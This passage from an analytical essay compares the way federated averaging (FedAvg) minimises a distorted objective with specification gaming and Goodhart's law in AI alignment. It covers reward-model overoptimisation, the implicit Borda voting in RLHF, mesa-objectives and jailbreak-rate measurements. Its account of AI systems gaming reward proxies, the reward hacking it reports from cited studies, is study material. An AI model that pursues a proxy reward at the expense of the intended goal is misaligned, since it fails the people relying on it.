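The DiLoCo paper reports training a model with 150 million parameters on web text, using eight workers that took 500 local steps per round. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 with 500 times less communication than ordinary training, which reached 15.30 with the same amount of data and computation. Increasing the number of local steps from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

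The perplexity of 15.02 came from an uneven split, in which each worker received a cluster of similar documents. A random split gave 15.08. The uneven split slowed training at first but did no lasting harm. This may be a case of the shared rule that Wang, Das and colleagues describe, because documents on different topics still follow largely the same rules of language.

Results for larger models provide less evidence about the wrong objective. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, using 30 local steps per round. With eight copies of the model training in parallel, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, the loss was 0.19% lower with two copies and 0.29% higher with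 four.

However, they divided every batch evenly among the copies. Clients with nearly identical data have nearly identical losses, so F and F̃ barely differ. Even a single copy, which has no other model to average with, beat ordinary training when it used the same server momentum. Some of the benefit therefore does not come from combining local models.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method that allows unequal work by letting groups of chips train at their own speeds, without the server waiting for all of them. The method matched ordinary training on text and image benchmarks at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 69.7 for ordinary training. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with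 58% for ordinary training.

If all groups use the same batch size, that system weights each one in proportion to its number of steps. This should do little harm if every group trains on a random sample of the same data. But if one fast group held all the French text, the model would probably favour French.

Uneven data may worsen results in such systems too. *HeLoCo* (2026) tests a method that corrects workers' updates when they conflict with the recent direction of the shared model. The correction beat both baselines when the data were uneven, even when all workers ran at similar speeds. The tests included five languages spread across five workers, which is more demanding than dividing the data evenly. However, beating two baselines doesn't show how far either baseline was from the intended minimum.

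### Whether anyone knows the price

Describing minimisation of the wrong objective as a price for less communication implies that the designer knowingly accepted it. A designer who believes that FedAvg minimises F has not accepted that trade-off, even if it happens to be a good one.

Making an informed choice does not require knowing x*. A developer with a budget of four rounds in Example B can train one model with ten local steps and another with one, then compare them on F. The better model is the right choice, whatever either method would eventually converge to. Language-model developers can make this comparison because they hold all the data and can run ordinary training as a baseline. The DiLoCo papers report such comparisons.

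Computing F exactly is much harder when the clients are phones. The 2020 paper by Charles and Konečný describes training for Google's keyboard that ran for 3,000 rounds with up to 500 phones in each, so at most 1.5 million phones took part, while the app has over a billion installations. At this scale, computing F exactly is nearly impossible, so developers evaluate models on whichever phones are available, and the result can have the same bias as training. Even in their own Stack Overflow experiments, Charles and Konečný used the average loss of the clients taking part in each round, measured before local training, instead of the loss over all clients.

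Drift can be worth accepting because the local steps that cause it also reduce the number of communication rounds. The extra weight that FedAvg gives to clients that take more local steps is harder to justify, since FedNova removes most of it without extra communication.

On phones, a comparison run with one local step per round would need many more rounds, and the designers were trying to reduce the number of rounds.

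## Whether anyone knows the intended objective

In federated learning, F is the standard for deciding which of two training runs produced the better model. Designers who misspecify a reward usually have no such formula for what they want. This difference matters less if the designer of the federated system simply copied the weights in F from the standard algorithm.

### Wish, design and result

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of exactly what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping away from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. The distinction comes from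 a 2018 framework by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, who presented it in the first post of DeepMind's safety blog, according to the announcement *new deepmind ai safety research blog*.

The boat-racing agent collected the bonuses it was rewarded for, but the reward did not capture what its designers wanted. In Example A, F gives both clients equal weight, as the designers want, but FedAvg fails to minimise F and takes the model to 75 instead of 50.

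The boat is an easy case, because its designers could have rewarded finishing first. Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which Rudner and Toner also discuss, is harder. It learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it gave high ratings to applicants who resembled them. After several months, engineers found that it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". They could tell this was wrong, but they had no formula for a strong candidate to compare the tool's ratings with. With FedAvg, such a comparison is possible. Wang and colleagues could design FedNova because they had the weights in both F̃ and F.

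Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that humans are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it formally. Designers can therefore make progress without a formal definition by watching what a system does, changing the reward and watching again. But each new reward is another proxy, and designers find its faults only when somebody notices bad behaviour.

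FedAvg also exposes an ambiguity in the definition of a design specification. Rudner and Toner describe it both as the specification incorporated into the system and as the proxy that the designer chooses. These are usually the same function, but with FedAvg the designer chooses F, while the step counts and the averaging rule incorporate F̃ into the system. If F̃ counts as the design specification, FedAvg's failure belongs in the same category as the boat's. It seems more useful to count F, because a designer who wrote down the wrong goal has to rethink it, while one who wrote F correctly only needs a different algorithm.

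### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers more often use a distinction that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues drew in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They worry that training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser, one that searches through possible actions for those that score well on an objective of its own, called the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects models. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

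For example, suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things. The agent gets the same reward in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully make its way to the furniture.

FedAvg's gap is not a learned goal of this kind. The model in Example A is a single number, which doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues compare such cases to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, not because it runs any optimisation. Similarly, a phone keyboard trained by FedAvg may predict some people's typing better than others', but it doesn't itself minimise F̃. Once training stops, F̃ has no further influence on what the model does. A large federated model could also contain a learned goal, but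 that would be a separate problem that could equally arise with all the data in one place.

It is less clear whether the gap counts as a failure of outer alignment. If the base objective is whatever criterion training uses to select models, then it is F̃, which differs from what the programmers want. But Hubinger and colleagues also describe outer alignment as matching the *specified loss function* to the intended goal. The specified loss function is F, which matches that goal perfectly. The two descriptions agree whenever training minimises the loss that the programmers wrote down, but FedAvg minimises F̃ instead.

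Maier and colleagues use "inner misalignment" more broadly, for any shortfall that remains when the objective is perfectly specified. FedAvg's gap falls under this definition, but so does the error of a network too small to fit its data. Neither term describes the gap well. The gap is between the loss the designers specified and the criterion training applies, which Hubinger and colleagues had no need to separate.

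### Where the weights come from

F is the intended objective in Example A because the example stipulates equal weights. In a real system, someone has to choose the weights, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) warns that "the weights define the target". If hospitals train a model together, weighting by sample size targets the pooled population of patients, while equal weighting targets the average hospital. Designers can also give extra weight to the hospital where they will use the model.

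Bi and colleagues describe four hospitals to show how hard the choice can be. Hospitals A and C treat more severe cases than B and D, while A and D use a new treatment more often. Outcomes may arise in similar ways in A and B but differently in C and D, and D may be where the model will be used. Each of these differences divides the hospitals into different groups, so a designer who knows only that their data differ can't tell whose data should count for more.

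Convention doesn't settle the intended objective either, because studies weight clients differently. McMahan and colleagues weighted clients by how much data each held, whereas all five case studies in Sun and Tao's article weight them equally. A method can also minimise its stated objective accurately without serving the model's purpose. Bi and colleagues point out that FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD address communication and drift for a chosen objective but do not establish that the objective is suitable.

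In Example A, let q be the weight that client 2 should have, regardless of what the designers wrote. The real objective is then lowest at x = 100q, and the loss at any model x exceeds that minimum by ½(x − 100q)². The table compares the minimum of F, at 50, with the minimum of F̃, at 75.

| Weight client 2 ought to have | Best model | Excess loss at 50 | Excess loss at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 312.5 | 1,250 |
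| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 312.5 |
| 0.625 | 62.5 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 312.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,250 | 312.5 |

So 75 is exactly right if client 2 should have three quarters of the weight, for instance because it represents three times as many people. It is better than 50 whenever client 2 should have more than 0.625 of the weight.

This could easily happen in practice. Suppose the designers weight both clients equally, and client 2 takes three steps because it has three times as much data. FedAvg then approaches the minimum of the data-weighted objective. If the designers chose equal weights out of habit but wanted every example to count equally, FedAvg would give them nearly what they wanted by accident. FedNova would then make the model worse by bringing it back to about 50.

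The designers could also make the opposite mistake and weight clients by data when they want them to count equally. The right answer is then 50, but F is lowest at 75, and the extra steps move the minimum of F̃ even further from 50, to 90.

The lucky case is unreliable because step counts also depend on processor speeds and background apps, which are unrelated to what anyone wants. But the case shows that closing the gap between F̃ and F is only worthwhile if someone had a reason for choosing F.

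### Refusing to fix the weights

In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) thought researchers had not carefully examined which loss federated learning is supposed to minimise. They considered it risky to weight the loss by data size, because the people who supply the data may differ from those who will use the model. In their example, most of the training data come from expensive phones, and 70% of the owners of those phones are software engineers or other technical users. Most phones in use have a very different mix of owners.

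Their solution is to prepare for many possible weights at once. They minimise what they call the agnostic loss:

agnostic loss of x = the largest value of λ_1F_1(x) + … + λ_mF_m(x) over all permitted weights λ_i

If all weights are permitted, this is simply the loss of the worst-off client.

They illustrate the difference with two clients whose examples are identical except for their labels. Client 1's labels are all 1, and client 2's are half 1 and half 0. A model can therefore only give the same probability of label 1 for every example. Equal weights lead to 0.75, and the agnostic loss leads to 0.5. The scores below are cross-entropy losses, which are high when a model gives the correct label a low probability.

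| Probability of label 1 | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (equal weights) | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 (agnostic loss) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mohri and colleagues use this example to prove that the worst-case loss of ordinary federated learning can exceed the agnostic model's by a fixed amount, here 0.14, even with unlimited data. But the agnostic model lowers the worst-case loss by raising client 1's loss by 0.41. A designer who cares about the average would reject it, so choosing the agnostic loss also means choosing whose interests matter.

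Designers also have to decide which weights to permit. In Example A, the agnostic loss is lowest at 50 if they permit all weights, and at 60 if they know that client 2 will account for between 60% and 90% of use and permit only those weights. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the guarantee for new data depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone typically holds only a few hundred. When there are many clients, Mohri and colleagues recommend grouping them into clusters.

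Some aims don't correspond to any choice of weights. In *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) add up how much a client's loss falls in the rounds it joins, then divide the total by the fraction of the time the client is available. They want this figure to be the same for every client. A phone that is available 20% of the time and whose loss falls by 1 in total has a figure of 5, as does a phone that is available 80% of the time and whose loss falls by 4. Such differences in availability are realistic, since 213 of the 1,000 devices in the records they used were available less than 5% of the time.

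Two training runs can end with the same model after different histories, so no function of the final model, including F, can express this aim. Whether anyone should adopt the aim is debatable, since it gives a phone no credit for improvements made while the phone was away. But Behfar and Mortier could write it down and measure it.

The same is true of every alternative discussed so far. A designer who can't decide between them can calculate them all, which is much easier than managing without a formula. In Example A, both clients' losses are 1,250 at 50, while at 75 they are 2,812.5 for client 1 and 312.5 for client 2. Anyone can use these numbers to work out which model is better under their own weights.

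However, this applies only to the weights. The client losses may themselves be proxies. The developers of a keyboard measure how well it predicts the next word, but they want it to make typing easier. This gap would exist even if all the data were on one machine, and correcting for unequal work or drift would not reduce it.

### A voting rule that nobody chose

There is an intermediate case in the way developers train language models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score r. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

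probability that a rater prefers a to b = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

This treats disagreement between raters as random error around one shared standard. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the case where raters want different things and the reward model can't tell who made which comparison. They proved that the model's scores then rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders responses by their average chance of winning a comparison with another response.

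Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda count. Otherwise, a small change to the response's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it, but these early versions assumed that a single set of scores explained everyone's choices.

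In an invented example, raters rank three responses, U, V and W, where W is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of V. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them U, V, W and 40% rank them V, W, U. V beats U in 40% of comparisons and W in all of them, so its average win rate is 70%. U beats each of the others in 60%. Under this rule, the reward model therefore gives V the highest score, even though most raters put U first.

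U would have won if the developers had not included W. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers. They also note that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. The implied rule is then Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests a response wins, and U also wins under that rule. How raters' views are combined therefore depends on which responses the developers happened to sample and how they prepared the labels, much as the weights in F̃ depend on step counts.

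The important difference is that the designers of a federated system can compare the weights in F̃ with the ones they intended. The developers of a reward model usually never wrote down how to combine raters who disagree, so they have nothing to compare the Borda count with. Even if they now settle on an aim, they may lack the data to pursue it. Suppose they want the response with the highest average utility, meaning how much each rater would value it. Both of these cases produce the rankings above:

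| | U, V, W for the 60% | U, V, W for the 40% | Average for U | Average for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If raters always choose the response they value more, they make the same comparisons in both cases, even though V is better in the first and U in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. A correction like FedNova's is impossible here because the information it would need was never collected.

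The problem is less severe if raters choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, because their comparisons then reflect how strong those preferences are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a bound for this case that depends on β, which is higher the more reliably raters choose the response they value more. The best response has at most about 1.2 times the average utility of the Borda winner when β is 1, and at most about 25 times when β is 10.

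Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of combining different standards. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot misbehave. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness data, 3.7% on the harmlessness data and 25.1% on both. In the combined data, nobody had decided how much helpfulness should make up for a given amount of harm.

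Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response. The response explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate data. Developers can use this drop to detect disagreement that a single score would not show. In one version of the method, judging responses by the bottom of their range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4%. Helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model. Developers still have to decide how cautious to be.

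Other researchers have tried to correct the voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a proof by Ge and colleagues that, if scores must be a linear function of a response's features, standard fitting can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy found that reweighting the comparisons can prevent this and make the ranking follow the majority in every pair, whenever such a ranking is possible.

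Hollender and Kraiczy's correction resembles FedNova, since both change weights to cancel a distortion. But designers who use FedNova have already specified the objective they intend, while Hollender and Kraiczy's correction assumes that majorities should prevail. In the example above, that would put U first, but someone who values broad acceptability might prefer V, which no rater ranks last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the voting rules implied by common training losses, so developers can at least find out which rule they are using. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects to any rule that always produces a single winner, even when there is no consensus, and proposes representing groups of raters in proportion to their size.

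Both problems can occur in the same system. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, used FedAvg to train a preference predictor, which can serve as a reward model, on data from several groups of users. Designers could use FedNova to correct for unequal numbers of local steps, but they would still have to choose among formulas for weighing groups that disagree. *APPA* (2026) reports that averaging the groups' rewards serves the worst-off groups poorly, while maximising the lowest reward reduces alignment overall. Its method shifts weight towards groups that have done badly so far, and improved results for the worst-off group by up to 28% compared with averaging.

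## Whether more training makes the intended objective worse

In overoptimisation, the usual sign of Goodhart's law, the goal improves at first and then gets worse while the proxy keeps improving. Depending on where training starts, FedAvg in Example A can show this pattern, improve F in every round, or worsen F in every round, even with the same clients, weights and step counts.

### Overoptimisation in reward models

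The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. Finally, they optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

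They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the KL divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score:

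best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Both curves rise and then fall, and the one for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With larger proxies, β was smaller and the decline was gentler. Penalising KL divergence, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

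Random error in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. The paper attributes most of the decline to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far developers can optimise with a given amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, although log M alone did almost as well for the smallest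 proxy. Their theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M, because a smaller limit wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

More data therefore helps a reward model, but slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise the square root of log M by only 40%. More data doesn't help in Example A, because the weights in F̃ would still be ¼ and ¾ if both clients collected ten times as much data and kept taking one and three steps.

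### Three starting points in Example A

With very small steps, FedAvg takes the model in Example A from any starting point to 75, which minimises F̃, whereas the minimum of F is at 50.

| Start | F at the start | Lowest F on the way | F at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 1,250, at 50 | 1,562.5 |
| 200 | 12,500 | 1,562.5, at 75 | 1,562.5 |
| 60 | 1,300 | 1,300, at 60 | 1,562.5 |

All three runs lower F̃ in every round and end with the same model, but only the run that starts from 0 shows overoptimisation. F falls throughout the run from 200 and rises throughout the run from 60.

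The run from 0 matches the best-of-n formula. After the model has moved a distance d, F has fallen by d × (50 − ½d), so α is 50 and β is ½. This match is weak evidence about the mechanism, because any quadratic loss along a straight line has this form. FedAvg also stops at d = 75, after losing a quarter of its best improvement, while the fitted best-of-n curve keeps falling without limit.

At a step size of 0.1, training settles at 73.05, and a run that starts at 0 passes 50 in its sixth round. F is then 1,251.5, and further training raises it to 1,515.7. Designers who could evaluate F after every round would keep the sixth model. In a run that starts at 200, they would have no reason to stop early, because F keeps falling as the model approaches 73.05.

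Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four things that can happen to the true reward as best-of-n or a similar method selects more strictly. The reward can improve throughout, improve and then worsen, worsen throughout, or worsen and then improve. In Example A, the starts at 200, 0 and 60 give the first three patterns. The fourth can't occur there, because F has a single valley and the model moves through it in one direction.

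Their theorem rules out any other pattern, which seems too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 60th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The expected reward of best-of-n then rises from 0.31 for a single answer to 0.57 for n = 4, falls to 0.29 for n = 25, and rises again to 0.63 for n = 100. But they are right that an imperfect proxy needn't cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every answer. Such a proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

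*Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, explains why the starting point matters with the example of a factory judged by the number of nails it makes. If the factory's mould is far too large, a smaller one yields more nails and better ones. Pursuing more nails does harm only later, once the factory has made every change that improves one thing without worsening another. The post argues that most real systems have already reached this stage, because people readily agree to improvements with no downside. In Example A, moving from 200 to 100 lowers both clients' losses. Between 0 and 100, any move that helps one client hurts the other, and F can rise or fall.

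### The region where F rises

The three starts are cases of a general rule, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model has many parameters and every client's loss has the same curvature in all directions. FedAvg then moves the model straight towards x̃, and F depends only on the distance to x*. For a small movement, the change in F is a positive multiple of:

(x − x*) · (x̃ − x)

This is positive, and so F rises, when the directions from x to x* and from x to x̃ are more than 90° apart. By Thales' theorem, this happens exactly when the model x is inside the ball whose diameter joins x* and x̃. In Example A, which has one parameter, the ball is the interval from 50 to 75.

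Since x̃ lies on the surface of the ball, a model that approaches it from the side facing x* passes through the inside first. The end of training therefore increases F from half of all starting directions. Similarly, for smooth losses in general, if x̃ is not a stationary point of F, then F increases at the end of training for a model that approaches x̃ from the side where F is lower.

However, the rise in F can be very small. Let θ be the angle at x̃ between the direction of the start and the direction of x*. Under equal curvature, F rises from its lowest point on the path by cos²θ times the final excess loss, which is F at x̃ minus the minimum of F. If the start is ten times as far from x* as x̃ is, and the directions from x* to the start and to x̃ are at right angles, the rise is about 1% of the excess loss. With millions of parameters, the angle between these directions is almost always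 close to a right angle for a distant random start. Designers who train from scratch might therefore see F fall and level off, with no visible sign of overoptimisation, and still end up with the whole excess loss.

If training starts close to x*, it causes almost all of the excess. This could happen when developers use FedAvg to fine-tune a model that already does well on F. The excess need not be large, though, since Wang, Das and colleagues found almost no average drift from x* on real users' data when all clients took the same number of steps.

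If curvature differs between directions, the path can bend, and F can rise before it falls. Suppose every client's loss has curvature 1 in x and 10 in y, F is lowest at (0, 0) and F̃ is lowest at (0, 1). Starting from (3, 0.2), small steps soon bring y close to 1, while x shrinks slowly. The excess loss rises from 4.7 to about 7.1 and then falls to 5. This is the fourth pattern on Khalaf and colleagues' list.

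### Why reinforcement learning overshoots

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation of overoptimisation that looks similar but works differently. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible behaviours form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Any reward is a linear function on this shape, so it increases at a constant rate in one direction.

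Training on a proxy first moves the behaviour in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, the true reward improves too. When the behaviour reaches a face of the polytope, it can't go any further in that direction, so it moves along the face instead. The proxy still improves, but more slowly, and the true reward may fall.

In an invented two-dimensional example, training stays inside a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4). The proxy is x and the true reward is x + y, so their directions are 45° apart. From (0.5, 1), training moves right until it reaches the sloping side at (1.5, 1), and the true reward rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Training then moves down that side to (2, 0), where the proxy is highest, and the true reward falls to 2.

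Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That is common enough to worry about, but most of the imperfect proxies did not produce overoptimisation.

They also derive a rule for stopping in time, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. The rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below a threshold, which is the sine of that limit times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the triangle, the length is 1 and the sine of 45° is 0.71, so the threshold is 0.71. The gain is 1 on the way to the side and 0.45 along it, so training stops at (1.5, 1). A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 20° would use a threshold of 0.34 and continue to the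 corner.

In the experiments, the rule always prevented the decline, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It is deliberately pessimistic, stopping training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still rise.

FedAvg has no walls, so its overshoot needs another explanation. In Example A, the slope of F is x − 50 and the slope of F̃ is x − 75, so they differ by 25 everywhere. Far from 75, both slopes are large and have the same sign, so the difference hardly matters. As the model approaches 75, the slope of F̃ shrinks to zero while the difference stays at 25.

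A similar stopping rule would end training once the slope of F̃ is smaller than 25 in magnitude. From 0, training stops at exactly 50, and from 60 it never starts. From 200, it stops at 100, where F is 2,500, although further training would bring F down to 1,562.5. Karwowski and colleagues measured the same kind of missed improvement. The rule is also of little use in FedAvg, because a designer who knows the step counts could correct the weights instead.

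### More rounds and more local steps

More training in FedAvg can mean running more rounds, which optimises the same surrogate further if the settings stay fixed, or having clients take more local steps per round, which changes the surrogate.

In Example B, where the curvatures are 1 and 10 and F is lowest at 90.9, suppose each client has time for 60 local steps of size 0.05 in total, starting from 0:

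| Rounds | Local steps per round | Final model | F above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 90.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 71.3 | 1,058 |
| 1 | 60 | 50.0 | 4,602 |

Each client does the same amount of computation in all three cases. With ten local steps per round, F improves in every round from this starting point, so there is no overoptimisation in the usual sense. The harm comes from grouping the steps into fewer rounds.

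More local steps don't always make the surrogate worse, and making each client optimise its own loss harder can bring the model closer to what the designers want. In Example A with a step size of 0.1, the fixed point is 73.05 when one client takes one step and the other takes three. It moves to 59.5 when they take 10 and 30. With unlimited steps it reaches x*, which is 50, because both clients finish at their own minima and, since their curvatures are equal, the average of those minima is x*.

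Designers can also change the surrogate during training. Charles and Konečný (2020) show that when all clients take the same number of local steps, FedAvg reaches x* if the step size decays over the rounds, but generally can't if it doesn't decay.

Language-model developers also change the proxy when they collect new human judgements during training and fit a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k such stages raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. These developers aim to make the proxy more accurate, whereas a designer who increases the number of local steps usually wants to save communication, and any effect on the accuracy of F̃ is incidental.

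The usual formal models of Goodhart's law describe what happens as someone optimises a fixed proxy harder. They can describe training for more rounds at fixed settings, but not taking more local steps per round, because that also changes the proxy. If a designer doubles the number of local steps and gets a worse model, the result therefore doesn't show that optimising a proxy too hard does harm.

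### Selecting models instead of training them

El-Mhamdi and Hoang represent optimisation as selection. They start with a population of options, such as papers or possible models, and write each option's measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is its value for the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M. They call it weak Goodhart when G and M are uncorrelated among the remaining options, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart when the correlation is negative, which makes further selection harmful.

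The outcome depends on the tails of the distributions, which describe how common extreme values are. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, their correlation falls to zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter, and the goal keeps improving. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, so that huge errors are not very rare, the goal improves, then declines and ends up no better than without selection. A high initial correlation does little to prevent this. One rough estimate is that even with a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% can be counterproductive.

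*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. It also defines the regimes differently:

| Regime | Correlation among the selected options | Average goal under extreme selection |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Reaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Reaches its maximum |
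| Weak | No condition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to its minimum |

The words "weak" and "strong" therefore mean different things in the two papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case strong because the correlation becomes negative. It is weak by the later definitions because the goal ends at its ordinary average rather than its minimum.

This applies to Example A with −F as the goal and −F̃ as the proxy, so that higher is better for both. Suppose someone draws models evenly from the range between 25 and 125 and keeps the tenth with the lowest F̃, which are those between 70 and 80. The correlation between the two losses drops from 0.46 to 0.05, but the mean excess of F over its minimum improves from 729 to 317. As selection gets stricter, the correlation approaches zero and the excess approaches 312.5. This is weak Goodhart by either definition, because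 the proxy stops being informative but selecting by it never makes the average model worse.

Training from 0 did make the model worse, with the same F and the same F̃. The two tests disagree because selection averages over models on both sides of 75, while a training run approaches 75 from one side. Moving from 65 to 75 raises F, but moving from 85 to 75 lowers it by more. In general, two models at 75 − u and 75 + u have the same F̃, and their average excess on F is ½u² + 312.5, which falls as u shrinks.

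The disagreement disappears if the population contains only models between 0 and 75, the ones on the path from 0:

| Models drawn from | Models kept | Correlation between F and F̃ | Mean excess of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 125 | All | 0.46 | 729 |
| 25 to 125 | Best tenth by F̃ | 0.05 | 317 |
| 0 to 75 | All | 0.92 | 313 |
| 0 to 75 | Best half by F̃ | −0.61 | 78 |
| 0 to 75 | Best tenth by F̃ | −0.96 | 228 |

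Selection now shows the familiar rise and fall. This is strong Goodhart by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition, but still weak by the later definitions. So the regime depends on which models are assumed to be available, as well as on the two losses. Maier and colleagues apply the same regimes to models drawn from a parameter space, where the choice of distribution matters just as much.

Tails matter less for FedAvg than for the cases in these papers. When scores have no upper limit, stricter selection can favour increasingly large discrepancies. But F̃ has a minimum, so strict selection in Example A leaves only models near 75, where F exceeds F̃ by about 625. Under the later definitions, any surrogate whose single minimum is at a different point from that of F gives at least weak Goodhart. This adds little to saying that training converges to a point that doesn't minimise F.

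In the LessWrong post *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*, Scott Garrabrant asked whether selecting from random samples is a good model of gradient descent. One reply describes an experiment that used a small neural network as the true goal and a second network, trained on 50 points from the first, as the proxy. The experimenters drew a million random points, then improved the same points with 50 steps of gradient descent on the proxy. At equal proxy scores, the points from gradient descent did worse on the true goal than the random ones. The result reversed when the proxy was trained to match the true goal's gradients instead of its values. A proxy that is good enough for choosing between finished models may therefore be a poor guide for training, and the reverse can also be true.

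*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, proposes monitoring the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window during training. In Example A, this would detect the harm in the run from 0, where the correlation turns negative once the model is past 50. The run from 200 ends at the same model, but its correlation would stay close to 1 throughout.

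## How much can be lost

All three runs in Example A end at 75, where F is 1,562.5, a quarter above its minimum of 1,250. Wang and colleagues give a general bound on such losses. Alignment researchers have proved that some proxies lead to unlimited harm, but their proofs rely on assumptions that FedAvg usually doesn't meet. It can meet them when a client is missing altogether.

### A bound from weights and client differences

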